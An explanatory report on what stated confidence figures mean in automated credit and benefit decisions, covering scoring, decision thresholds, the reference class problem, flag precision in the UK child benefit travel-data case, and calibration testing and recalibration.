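# Confidence Levels in Automated Loan and Benefit Decisions, and How to Explain Them to the People Who Act on Them

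## How an application becomes a score and a decision

Banks, benefit agencies and other bodies use computer systems to score and check applications. Such a system takes the facts on a form, often adds records from elsewhere, and returns a result: a yes or no, a number of points, a percentage, or a note that two figures in the file do not match. In some organisations that result settles the case, while in others a member of staff sees it on a screen and decides. A number such as 80 may or may not measure how sure the system is, depending on how the system produced it, and is easy to misread.

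The applicant is the person who asks for the loan or benefit. The reviewer is the loan officer or caseworker who sees the system's output and can accept or change it. The accountable owner is the person or body that answers for the system and for the decisions staff make with it, such as a bank's head of credit risk or a state benefit agency.

### From the form to the appeal

Suppose someone in Germany asks a bank for an instalment loan of 6,000 euros. The applicant enters income, rent, employment and existing debts on a form. The bank adds what it can see in the applicant's current account and requests a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people pay their bills. One such bureau, SCHUFA, says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the country's federation of consumer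 organisations.

The bureau, the bank or both use these data to compute a score, the number that a system gives an application. SCHUFA's current score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria, so consumers can redo the calculation. A consumer with no payment disruptions (defaults, collection proceedings, insolvency filings) gets 264 points for that criterion, according to the law firm PwC Legal. Someone who has settled a disruption gets 100 points at first, 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score while a disruption remains open, so banks have to judge some applicants without one. According to a German study summarised by the science news service idw, the bureau's information matters less when a bank's own customer applies than when an online shop knows little about the buyer, and a recorded default affects the decision more than the score does.

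The bank then compares the score with a threshold. The system recommends approval if the score is above the threshold and refusal if it is below. Some lenders keep a middle band of scores for which the system makes no recommendation and passes the case to a person, which is called abstention. The loan officer sees the recommendation, perhaps with a percentage next to it, and either follows or overrides it. The bank then sends out its decision, and a refused applicant can ask why.

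In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that where a score largely determines whether a company signs a contract, the scoring itself counts as an automated decision under EU data protection law. The applicant can then demand human review, comment on the decision and contest it. Applicants need information to use those rights, and they do not always get it. vzbv examined complaints that reached consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, around SCHUFA's switch to its new score. People reported that their scores had dropped suddenly although nothing in their finances had changed. One, with more than 300,000 euros available and no debts, had a score of 695. Some who asked for reasons received only general explanations. The centres had written up especially striking cases, so the complaints cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

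Benefit applications follow a similar route, but the score may come after a person has made a first decision. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, applicants complete a long questionnaire and document their answers. Nonprofit caseworkers often help them, but workers in government agencies decide (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs in social services*). *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes an extra step that some states have added. After a caseworker has worked out eligibility and the benefit amount, an experienced colleague checks selected cases before any money goes out and returns those with mistakes. A statistical model may score the cases to select which ones are checked.

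State auditors later re-examine a random sample of cases and interview the households again. The state is the accountable owner. From October 2027, a state whose over- and underpayments reach 6 percent of benefits must pay a share of the cost of benefits that starts at 5 percent.

### Rules, learned scores and language models

Much of a benefit decision is arithmetic under a fixed rule. The US Department of Agriculture's *SNAP* (2026), a memorandum to state agencies, lists the standard limits on gross monthly income for the year from October 2026. In the 48 contiguous states, the limit is $1,729 for a person living alone and $3,575 for a household of four. Software that applies the limit compares it with the applicant's recorded income and returns yes or no, without a probability, even though the income figure may be wrong. If a caseworker types $1,967 instead of $1,697 for a person living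 alone, the software finds an eligible person ineligible, and nothing in the output shows the error. The rule can also be coded incorrectly, which could affect every household it covers. Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) presents four experiments on whether AI could speed up the translation of benefit policy into code.

A statistical score, by contrast, comes from past cases with known outcomes. Credit scoring often uses a method called logistic regression, which gives each characteristic of an applicant, such as income or an earlier default, the weight that best fits the record of who repaid. For a new applicant the system adds up the weighted characteristics to a sum *s* and converts it into a probability *p*:

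*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The system converts the sum into a predicted probability, its estimate of how likely it is that a named event will happen or a named fact is true in a given case. A sum of 0 gives 50 percent, 1.39 gives 80 percent and 2.20 gives 90 percent. Lenders often rescale this probability into points, which preserve the ranking of applicants but hide the percentage. SCHUFA replaced percentages with points "for the sake of clarity", and the points do make the sum easy to follow. But a loan officer cannot tell from a score of 695 alone how many people with that score repay. To find out, someone has to count outcomes among past customers with the same score.

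The meaning of a percentage also depends on the event it refers to. Chohlas-Wood trained a model on audited SNAP cases from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 to predict whether a payment is wrong by more than the official tolerance, which was $56 in 2024. If this model gives a case 80 percent, that is the estimated chance of such a payment error. The household may well be eligible, and the agency may be paying it too little. Only a test against outcomes can show whether the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80 in 100 such cases contain an error.

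Language models, the programs behind chatbots, generate text in response to text, and some answer questions from staff. In May 2026 the civic technology nonprofit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic announced a tool that answers caseworkers' questions, such as how a change in a client's income affects benefits. The tool answers in plain language and cites its sources, and the caseworker still makes the eligibility decision, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026).

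Other language models could read the case file. Chohlas-Wood simulated one that compares the documents with the caseworker's entries and calculations, and raises a flag where they disagree. A flag means that something in the case is probably wrong or needs a check. For example, the model would flag a pay stub that doesn't match the typed wage. It would miss a job that the applicant never disclosed if the documents show no trace of it, which is usually the case. The statistical model might still rank that household high because similar households have had errors before. Flags and answers to policy questions are not probabilities. A language model will add a percentage if asked, but it generates that percentage as text, and how far to trust it is a separate question.

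### Future events, present facts and predicted poverty

A loan score is a prediction of whether the applicant will keep up the payments, and the bank can find out only by lending. Further checking can reduce the doubt but not remove it, so the bank has to act on a probability. Eligibility for SNAP, by contrast, is mostly a present fact under a legal rule, and an agency that is unsure of a household's income can ask for another pay stub. If the agency instead refused every household with an 80 percent chance of being eligible, four out of five of those households would have had a right to the benefit, and a phone call might have settled whether they qualified.

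*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) explains that governments in developing countries rarely observe the incomes of the households their benefit programmes are meant to help, so they predict those incomes instead. The usual tool is the proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from visible characteristics such as housing quality, education and possessions. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use it, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026).

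Togo had no household register to support such a test when the pandemic struck in 2020. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how the government extended its emergency cash programme, Novissi, to the rural poor. Satellite images helped to identify the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. To rank people within them, the researchers surveyed phone subscribers by telephone, matched the answers of 8,915 of them to records of their phone use, and trained a model on those records. The model estimated each subscriber's living standards rather than the probability that they were poor, and the programme paid the people with the lowest estimates. It had money for 29 percent of the people in these areas, so the budget set the threshold.

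A system of this kind can make a false refusal, which turns away someone who should have received the money, or a false approval, which grants it to someone who should not have. Aid researchers call these exclusion and inclusion errors. When Aiken and colleagues checked the method against their survey, they found that choosing recipients by phone data would have reached 47 percent of the poorest 29 percent. Paying everyone in the poorest cantons would have reached 33 percent, and choosing by prefecture, a larger unit, 39 percent. Because the number of people paid in the simulation equalled the number counted as poor, the same figures give the share of recipients who were poor. A lottery would bring that share close to the base rate, meaning how common an outcome is among all the cases considered, which here was 29 percent. Choosing by canton was therefore only slightly better than a lottery,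 while the phone model was clearly better but still missed 53 percent of the poorest group.

Even the 47 percent figure rests on an imperfect measure of poverty. The telephone survey could not measure consumption, so the researchers used a proxy means test to determine who was truly poor, and that test captured only about 48 percent of the variation in consumption. The figure also leaves out people the model never scored. About 15 percent of households had no phone, some adults had no voter ID, only around 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 percent of those who tried succeeded. The policy blog Devpolicy notes that average accuracy can rise while the same households are still missed.

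Phone data is also less accurate than some other predictors, where those are available. In Bangladesh it identified 32 percent of the poorest households, while a proxy means test identified 52 percent. But phone data costs less there. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) found it the better choice when the budget is small relative to the number of households to screen, because a survey would then use much of the budget.

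### What each error costs

Togo's threshold followed from a budget. A lender can derive one from the cost of its two errors. Suppose the bank gains 600 euros when a customer repays the loan and loses 5,400 when the customer defaults. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the bank can expect from each approval

*p* × 600 − (1 − *p*) × 5,400 euros.

This is positive only if 6,000*p* is greater than 5,400, that is, if *p* exceeds 90 percent. At 95 percent the bank gains 300 euros on average, at 90 percent it breaks even, and at 80 percent it loses 600. The bank therefore refuses an applicant who is 80 percent likely to repay. Refusing 100 such applicants results in 80 false refusals, which would have brought in 48,000 euros, but avoids 20 false approvals, which would have cost 108,000.

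In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, so it depends only on their ratio. A loss nine times the gain gives a threshold of 90 percent. *An Interaction-Aware Decision Framework for FDIC-Assisted Distressed Bank Acquisitions* (2026) assumes a loss three times the gain, which gives 75 percent. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same reasoning outside finance, to decide when a donated kidney should leave the normal waiting-list sequence.

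An 80 percent chance of repayment is low compared with the base rate. German borrowers repaid 98.1 percent of instalment loans reliably in 2024 and had problems with 1.9 percent, according to SCHUFA figures in Epoch Times' *Ratenkredite auf Rekordniveau*. An applicant with a 20 percent chance of default is roughly ten times as risky as the typical borrower. The 98.1 percent somewhat overstates how reliably all applicants would repay, because it covers only people whom lenders had already approved. Nobody observes how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. Swissinfo's *Konsumkreditmarkt schrumpft mit rekordhoher Ablehnungsquote* reported that Swiss lenders turned down 37 percent of applications for consumer credit, leasing and credit cards in 2025.

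Real costs are not fixed amounts like 600 and 5,400. In the credit-scoring model in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), the loss from a default grows with the customer's credit line, and the cost of a false refusal takes into account what the lender can expect from lending the same money to someone else, so each loan can have its own threshold. A lender may also start from a limit on overall risk. *FedIncome* (2026) chooses the highest debt-to-income cap that keeps the default rate among all approved borrowers under a set limit. Because this limit applies to the average, very safe borrowers can offset others whose loans lose money.

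All of these calculations count the lender's costs but leave out the harm a refusal does to the applicant, who may need the loan for a car to get to work. A benefit agency has to weigh a family's missed food money against an overpayment, and it can't use an interest rate to do so. The accountable owner must decide how much weight each error gets, and the reviewer has to work with the resulting threshold. A loan officer who sees only "80 percent likely to repay" and a recommendation to refuse cannot tell whether the system has made a mistake or the bank has set its threshold at 90 percent.

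## What "80 percent certain" can mean

A loan officer who reads "80 percent likely to repay" at least knows which event the figure refers to. If a screen shows only "confidence: 80%" beside a recommendation, the stated confidence (the figure or words of certainty the reviewer sees) can stand for at least six different claims.

### Six claims behind one figure

| What "80 percent" may claim | What the reviewer should ask |
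|---|---|
| The applicant has an 80 percent chance of repaying | Repaying what, and by when? How many past applicants with this figure did so? |
| The recommended decision is right with 80 percent probability | What would make it right: the later outcome, the legal rule or an experienced colleague's judgement? |
| The system is right in 80 percent of all cases | Who measured this, and on which cases? How often would a system be right if it gave everyone the same answer? |
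| 80 percent of the system's flags are correct | How many flagged cases has someone investigated to the end, and in how many was the problem real? |
| The case resembles past approvals | Who approved those cases, and how did they turn out? |
| The score is 80 on some scale | Where does the scale start and end? What share of people with a score of 80 repaid? |

An applicant's chance of repaying can differ greatly from the chance that the recommendation is right. Under the 90 percent threshold, for example, a bank refuses an applicant who is 80 percent likely to repay. If a refusal is right only when the applicant would have defaulted, this one has a 20 percent chance of being right. "Refuse, 80 percent" on a screen could therefore mean that the applicant would probably repay or would probably default, and the loan officer has to know which.

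Overall accuracy is a single figure for the whole system, so it is the same for an easy application as for a doubtful one. It also depends heavily on the base rate. At the German repayment rate, a program that predicted repayment for every borrower would be right 98.1 percent of the time but would find no defaults.

If the figure measures resemblance to past approvals, it estimates how earlier staff would have decided. This is true of a model trained on a bank's old decisions or a university's old admissions. If the bank's staff were too hard on self-employed applicants, the model will give such applicants low figures regardless of how well they repay. The meaning of a score of 80 also depends on the scale. SCHUFA's scale starts at 100, so it has no score of 80. Elsewhere, 80 may be a rank, meaning that the applicant scored better than 80 percent of applicants. Where nearly everyone repays,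 most of the people ranked lower would repay too.

Percentages in public life have the same ambiguity. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives examples including a television forecaster's 30 percent chance of rain and Barack Obama's remark that it was "a 55/45 situation" whether Osama bin Laden was in the house that American troops raided. The rain is a future event, but bin Laden was either there or not, and the 55 percent described how much the president's advisers knew. Benefit eligibility is usually like the second example, so a caseworker who has just seen a pay stub can reasonably be more certain than a system without that information.

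### Eighty of a hundred similar cases

"80 percent certain" is easiest to test when it is read as a frequency, meaning that 80 of 100 past applicants like this one repaid. Dawid, a statistician, calls this an enumerative probability, which is the number of individuals in a set who have a given attribute, divided by the size of the set. It describes the set and does not identify which applicants will default.

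A bank can only count the customers it has had. Suppose 400 of them had the same score as the new applicant and 320 repaid, which is 80 percent. If the bank treats the 400 as a random sample of all the people who might apply with that score, it can calculate a range for the repayment rate in the wider group:

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400)

This gives a range of 76 to 84 percent, which statisticians call a 95 percent confidence interval. The confidence level, 95 percent, describes the method. If the bank drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the group's true repayment rate. An analyst who chooses a 99 percent level gets a wider interval, from 75 to 85 percent, but the applicants' chances of repaying stay the same. The confidence level is therefore neither the applicant's chance of repaying nor the chance that the bank's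 decision is right. A reviewer who sees "95 percent confidence" on a screen should ask whether it describes the individual case or a method like this one.

The bank draws only one sample, so the repeated samples are imaginary. Dawid makes this point about the significance test, which is closely related to the interval. Statisticians almost always explain the test's 5 percent error rate through "many hypothetical repetitions of the same procedure", and he regards these repetitions as only a useful aid to the imagination.

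### Which hundred cases?

To say that 80 of 100 similar applicants repaid, someone has to decide what counts as similar. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers, showing whether each rented or owned a home and was a new or long-standing customer. The numbers who repaid are as follows.

| | Renters | Homeowners | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customers | 125 of 250 (50%) | 215 of 250 (86%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |
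| Long-standing customers | 215 of 250 (86%) | 245 of 250 (98%) | 460 of 500 (92%) |
| All | 340 of 500 (68%) | 460 of 500 (92%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

A long-standing customer who rents now applies for a loan. Among all borrowers, 80 percent repaid. The figure is 68 percent among renters, 92 percent among long-standing customers and 86 percent among people who are both. All four figures are correct, and each describes a group the applicant belongs to. With a threshold of 90 percent, the bank approves the loan if it looks only at the length of the customer relationship and refuses it if it uses any of the other three figures.

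The reference class problem is the difficulty of choosing the group, or reference class, in which to count. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described it in 1949, and *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) opens its discussion of the problem with his passage. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) uses the example of a woman called Alice and her probability of dying within the next 12 months. A forecaster can pick a group that includes Alice and report the share of its members who died in a 12-month period, but Alice belongs to many groups.

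Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. In the table, that is long-standing customers who rent, with 86 percent. The advice helps, but the groups soon become too small for reliable statistics. If the bank adds age, occupation, district and the purpose of the loan, the 250 people shrink to a handful, and then to the applicant alone, who has no repayment record for this loan yet. There may also be more than one narrowest group. A bank that knew the totals for renters and for long-standing customers, but had never combined the two sets of records, would have 68 percent for the first group, 92 percent for the second, and no rule for choosing between them.

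### Whether one person has a probability at all

The applicant may have no single true probability of repaying for the four figures to estimate. The same question arises in medicine. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews evidence that valid methods can give the same patient very different risks. If each patient had a true risk, statistical variation could explain the disagreement. The paper examines the alternative, that no true risk exists, and shows that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the members of a population.

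For example, a model based on the bank's table could give everyone 80 percent, or it could score borrowers by housing, by how long they have been customers, or by both. All four models would be perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 borrowers, because in every group a model distinguishes, the share who repay matches its prediction. The model that uses both facts separates good risks from bad ones more sharply, so a lender has good reason to prefer it. But its 86 percent is not necessarily the applicant's true probability, since one more fact could split the group again.

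Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem of choosing a group remains even if a probability is a degree of belief about one case, or a physical tendency in it, rather than a frequency. He finds versions of the problem in the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability as well as the frequency one. In his view, the interpretations that avoid it do so by saying too little about why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. "The probability that she repays" is incomplete in the way that "the distance to Berlin" is, and becomes definite once someone adds what it is conditional on. Hájek concedes that this leaves open the practical question of which condition to use when a decision depends on the probability.

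Devanesan raises that question in response to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller, who had proposed that doctors read probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan argues that a doctor's degree of belief should be based on evidence, and that deciding which evidence should constrain it again requires choosing a group. A loan officer who feels "80 percent sure" faces the same choice.

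Dawid first works from groups towards the individual, but finds no entirely satisfactory account of individual risk. He then takes individual risks as given and asks what they imply for groups. At the least, the average risk in a group should match the share of its members to whom the event happens. If this has to hold in every group that one could pick out with the information available, the individual risks are essentially unique, but only relative to that information, and usually nobody can compute them. Dawid concludes that individual risk remains "highly problematic at a deep philosophical level" and that people can still make good use of it if they know the pitfalls.

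More recently, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". It treats probabilities as constructed by people using models and tied to the world by calibration. If there is no single true value, two models that give different figures for one applicant need not contradict each other. That is a fair account of what probabilities are, but the bank still has to pick a model before it can approve or refuse the application.

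Large numbers of predictions make the choice easier. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that a system which predicts for many people at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem efficiently, although these tools cannot solve it for one individual. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* relies on a test of this kind, which compares a model's average prediction for a group with the group's actual outcomes. A model that fails the test in any of the groups chosen beforehand is wrong. If one model's predictions for a group average 70 percent and another's average 90 percent, at most one of them can match the group's record.

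A bank can check and defend its percentages without settling whether each applicant has a true probability of repaying. It can say that 80 percent of past borrowers with certain listed characteristics repaid, but it cannot defend the bare statement "your chance of repaying is 80 percent". The loan officer can also use the list of characteristics to see when to depart from the figure, for example if the applicant has just signed a permanent job contract and the model does not use that fact.

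### Why most flags can be wrong

The precision of a flag is the share of flagged cases in which the suspected problem is real. People easily confuse it with the share of real problems the system finds, and the two can be very different when problems are rare.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. A check catches 80 percent of the wrong claims and clears 80 percent of the correct ones.

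| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct claims | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The check flags 230 claims and is right about 40 of them, a precision of 17 percent. Yet it handles 800 of the 1,000 claims correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 80 percent accurate. A caseworker who takes that to mean a flagged claim is 80 percent likely to be wrong will misjudge most of the flagged claimants. Precision is low because the base rate of wrong claims is low. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so a fifth of the correct claims (190) is far more than four fifths of the wrong ones (40).

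In general, if *b* is the base rate of wrong claims, *s* the share of wrong claims that the check catches and *c* the share of correct claims that it clears, then

precision = *b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*)).

When the same check flags a claim as wrong, it is right 80 percent of the time if half of all claims are wrong, 50 percent if a fifth are wrong and 4 percent if one in a hundred is. A supplier's test on a file with equal numbers of right and wrong claims will therefore greatly overstate how often the check's flags are right in ordinary work. If 5 percent of claims are wrong, the check would have to clear about 99 percent of the correct claims, while still catching 80 percent of the wrong ones, for 80 percent of its flags to be right.

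A flag with a precision of 17 percent is still useful. A flagged claim has a 17 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 5 percent for claims overall and 1.3 percent for cleared claims. That difference justifies reviewing flagged claims first, but not stopping payments before someone has reviewed them.

### Child benefit and travel records

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which also pays child benefit, stopped payments before questioning the claimants. Parents can generally claim only while they live in the UK, and HMRC had no reliable way to tell when they moved abroad. The Home Office, the interior ministry, compared child benefit records with airline passenger data and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what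 followed.

HMRC began with a pilot in 2024, based on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. It investigated 4,183 matches and found 2,245 of these people ineligible, which was 54 percent of the matches but only about 1 percent of the sample. The matching also wrongly flagged roughly 1 percent of the remaining claimants. Because that group was so large, the 1,938 people wrongly flagged made up 46 percent of the matches. The travel data were therefore a strong signal, but a matched family was still only slightly more likely to be ineligible than eligible.

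HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where someone lived. Passengers' details were recorded before the journey, so the data included people who then cancelled. It also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry seemed never to have returned. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked the payroll tax records for a current UK job and dropped 527 matches, leaving 3,656 enquiries. Of these, 61 percent ended in a finding of ineligibility. The success rate falls to 54 percent if the dropped matches are counted too.

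HMRC told the auditors that the high rate, 61 percent, confirmed its decision to suspend payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. But at that rate, 39 of every 100 families lose money they are owed until they can prove their entitlement.

For the full rollout, which started in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff and judged the payroll check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. The travel data also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. HMRC says its staff, not a computer, made each decision to suspend.

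The best-known figures about the outcome, which come from a hearing in January 2026 printed in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026), were wrong. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that by the end of December 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, or 71 percent, had proved eligible. He said HMRC had found 1,109 ineligible, and about 5,600 enquiries were still open. The press repeated these numbers, for example in Dunton's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (2026). HMRC corrected them in March because it had counted cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In a letter to the committee in September, Marks (2026) gave monthly figures, rounded to hundreds.

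| Position at | Eligible | Ineligible | Open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 | 6% |
| End of December 2025, corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

About 14,400 families, or 60 percent, were entitled to the money HMRC had stopped. The flag's precision was about 39 percent.

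The figure jumped from 8 to 41 percent because families entitled to the money had every reason to reply quickly, while HMRC could not close the case of someone who never answered until the deadlines had passed. The National Audit Office found that by the end of December HMRC had finished 93 percent of the cases that ended in eligibility and 10 percent of those that ended in ineligibility. At the January hearing, the committee's chair took the 1,109 to mean that 5 percent of the claims were fraudulent, and Marks replied that the share would probably settle between 30 and 50 percent. With the corrected December counts, anyone could have been certain only that it would lie between 4 percent, if all 10,000 open cases proved eligible, and 46 percent, if none did. The same caution applies to the relaunched scheme, where HMRC found almost half of the closed cases ineligible but by late July had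 closed only about 650 of nearly 4,100.

Some closed cases may have been decided wrongly. HMRC counts people who never replied as ineligible, and some of them may have missed the letter. About 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal, according to *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* in The Detail, which uncovered the problems jointly with the *Guardian*. Some ineligible claimants may also have been cleared, because HMRC let many suspended claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the auditors think made it easier to pass. Such errors could move the 39 percent up or down by several points, but probably not to 80.

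Here too, the probability depends on the reference class. Across the UK, a suspended claimant had about a 39 percent chance of being ineligible. In Northern Ireland, HMRC found only 82 of 826 (10 percent) ineligible, because many people there fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin and across a land border where crossings are not recorded. The pilot had included perhaps 140 cases from Northern Ireland, too few for anyone to notice the difference. HMRC later found that Northern Irish families who had travelled to places other than Ireland were ineligible about as often as claimants in the rest of the UK, and it began to include them again.

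Since March 2026 HMRC has checked payroll records first and given families a month to reply before it suspends anything. The Department for Work and Pensions, the UK's main benefits ministry, has set a similar limit on a new scheme in which banks flag accounts that may break the rules on savings or time abroad. Its *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing", and staff may not decide anyone's entitlement on the bank's information alone. The announcement includes the amount the scheme is expected to save but no estimate of how many flags will be right. The ministry is starting with a trial phase, which could supply that estimate if staff follow every flagged case to its end.

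## Testing whether stated confidence is accurate

An organisation that has followed enough cases to their end can check its percentages against what happened. A lender, for example, can count how many of the people with an 80 percent predicted probability of repaying did repay. If the shares match at every level of prediction, the system is calibrated. In symbols, let *S* be the predicted probability and let *Y* be 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. Calibration means that

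P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*

for every value *s* that the system gives. The left-hand side is the share of repayers among all applicants with the prediction *s*, which *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting imperfect estimates, calls the calibration function. Organisations rarely test their models for calibration, according to Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal analysis of how systems should handle their own doubtful predictions.

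### Counting outcomes at each level

A bank might test its system on 1,000 past loans with known outcomes. The system must not have learned from these loans, because a model nearly always fits its training cases better than new ones. The bank groups the loans by predicted probability of repayment and counts the repayments in each group.

| Predicted | Loans | Repaid | Observed | Gap (points) | Gap that chance usually explains |
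|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 470 | 94% | 1 | up to 1.9 |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 | up to 4.5 |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10 | up to 6.8 |

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration. All three of the bank's points lie below the diagonal, so the system overestimates the chance of repayment, most of all for the weakest applicants.

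Some gap would appear even if the system were perfectly calibrated, because 300 borrowers who each have an 80 percent chance will rarely produce exactly 240 repayments. In 95 of 100 such groups the observed share would fall within

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 300) = 0.045,

or 4.5 points, of the prediction. The 5-point gap in the middle group slightly exceeds that, which is weak evidence of a fault, since with three groups there is about a 14 percent chance that at least one crosses its limit by luck. The 10-point gap in the bottom group is much harder to put down to chance. A small test can easily miss a real fault: the bank would need about 1,500 loans at 80 percent before a gap of 2 points stood out.

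The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. It is the average gap, ignoring its direction, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 points.

A perfectly calibrated system would still score about 1.5 points on 1,000 loans divided in this way, so an ECE means little without the number of cases behind it. Real systems give thousands of different figures, which the analyst has to group into bins, and the ECE also depends on how those bins are formed. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, uses ten bins of equal width, while other researchers use ten bins with equal numbers of cases. Where nearly everyone repays, equal widths put most loans in the bin from 90 to 100 percent, and errors within that bin can cancel out. If half the borrowers in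 it had a predicted 99 percent chance of repaying, the other half had 91 percent, and 95 percent of each half repaid, the bin would show no gap between prediction and outcome.

The average also doesn't show which errors affect decisions. A lender with a threshold of 75 percent would approve the middle group expecting a profit but would only break even. A lender with a threshold of 90 percent would refuse the middle and bottom groups with or without recalibration.

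### Calibrated and useless

The easiest way to achieve perfect calibration is to give everyone the base rate. In the example, 795 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid, so a system that gave each of them 79.5 percent would have an ECE of zero. But it would not help a loan officer, because it would recommend the same decision for every applicant.

The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between the prediction, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome:

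Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)².

Lower is better. A prediction of 95 percent costs 0.0025 if the borrower repays and 0.9025 if the borrower defaults. With *o* for the overall share who repaid, and *pₖ*, *oₖ* and *wₖ* for the prediction, the observed share and the proportion of cases in group *k*, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = Σ *wₖ*(*pₖ* − *oₖ*)² − Σ *wₖ*(*oₖ* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

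The first sum measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how far the groups' repayment rates lie from the overall rate, and it lowers the score because a system that separates good risks from bad ones is more useful. The last term depends only on the base rate. For the bank's table the result is

0.003 − 0.029 + 0.163 = 0.137.

A system that gave every borrower 79.5 percent would be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, and it would score 0.163. The bank's system is miscalibrated but clearly better, at 0.137. Correcting its percentages would improve the score only to 0.134, because most of the remaining score comes from the difficulty of telling borrowers apart.

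Credit researchers usually report a third measure, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen repayer a better figure than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the bank's system reaches 0.77. The AUC depends only on how the system ranks applicants. If the system gave 30, 20 and 10 percent instead of 95, 80 and 60, its AUC would still be 0.77, even though the percentages would be badly wrong. A supplier that reports only the AUC has therefore not shown whether the percentages on the screen are accurate.

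### Correcting the percentages

If a system ranks applicants well but its percentages are off, the bank can keep the model and translate its output. This is called recalibration. Platt scaling, the simpler of the two common methods, starts from the sum *s* that a logistic model computes before turning it into a probability, or from the equivalent value for another kind of model. It then fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to cases with known outcomes:

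*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*as* + *b*))).

Changing *b* moves all predictions up or down, and changing *a* spreads them out or pulls them together. For the bank's table, setting *a* to about 1.08 and *b* to about −0.42 turns 95, 80 and 60 percent into 94, 75 and 50 percent.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. It sorts the cases by score, merges neighbouring groups whose observed rates are in the wrong order, and replaces each prediction with the rate in its group. If 72 percent repaid in one group and 68 percent in an equally large group with better scores, both get 70 percent. The method can correct distortions of almost any shape, but with few cases it also fits chance patterns in the sample. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) reports that for models predicting cancer survival, Platt scaling largely corrected the probabilities but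 isotonic regression did not help, probably because it had too little data.

How much recalibration helps depends on the model. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports that on the German Credit data, a standard test set of 1,000 applications, Platt scaling cut ECE by 82 percent for neural networks but by less than 2 percent for random forests, which average many decision trees. Errors often remain even when the correction is based on the same organisation's recent cases. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) applied Platt scaling to predictions of whether new employees at three firms would stay for 90 days. The average gap fell from 8.4 to 5.4 points at the first firm, from 8.8 to 5.9 at the second and from 6.3 to 3.8 at the third.

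Anyone who recalibrates a system needs one set of cases to fit the correction and another to test it. The correction changes the percentages a loan officer sees but does not improve the ranking, so the same applicants stay at the top of the list.

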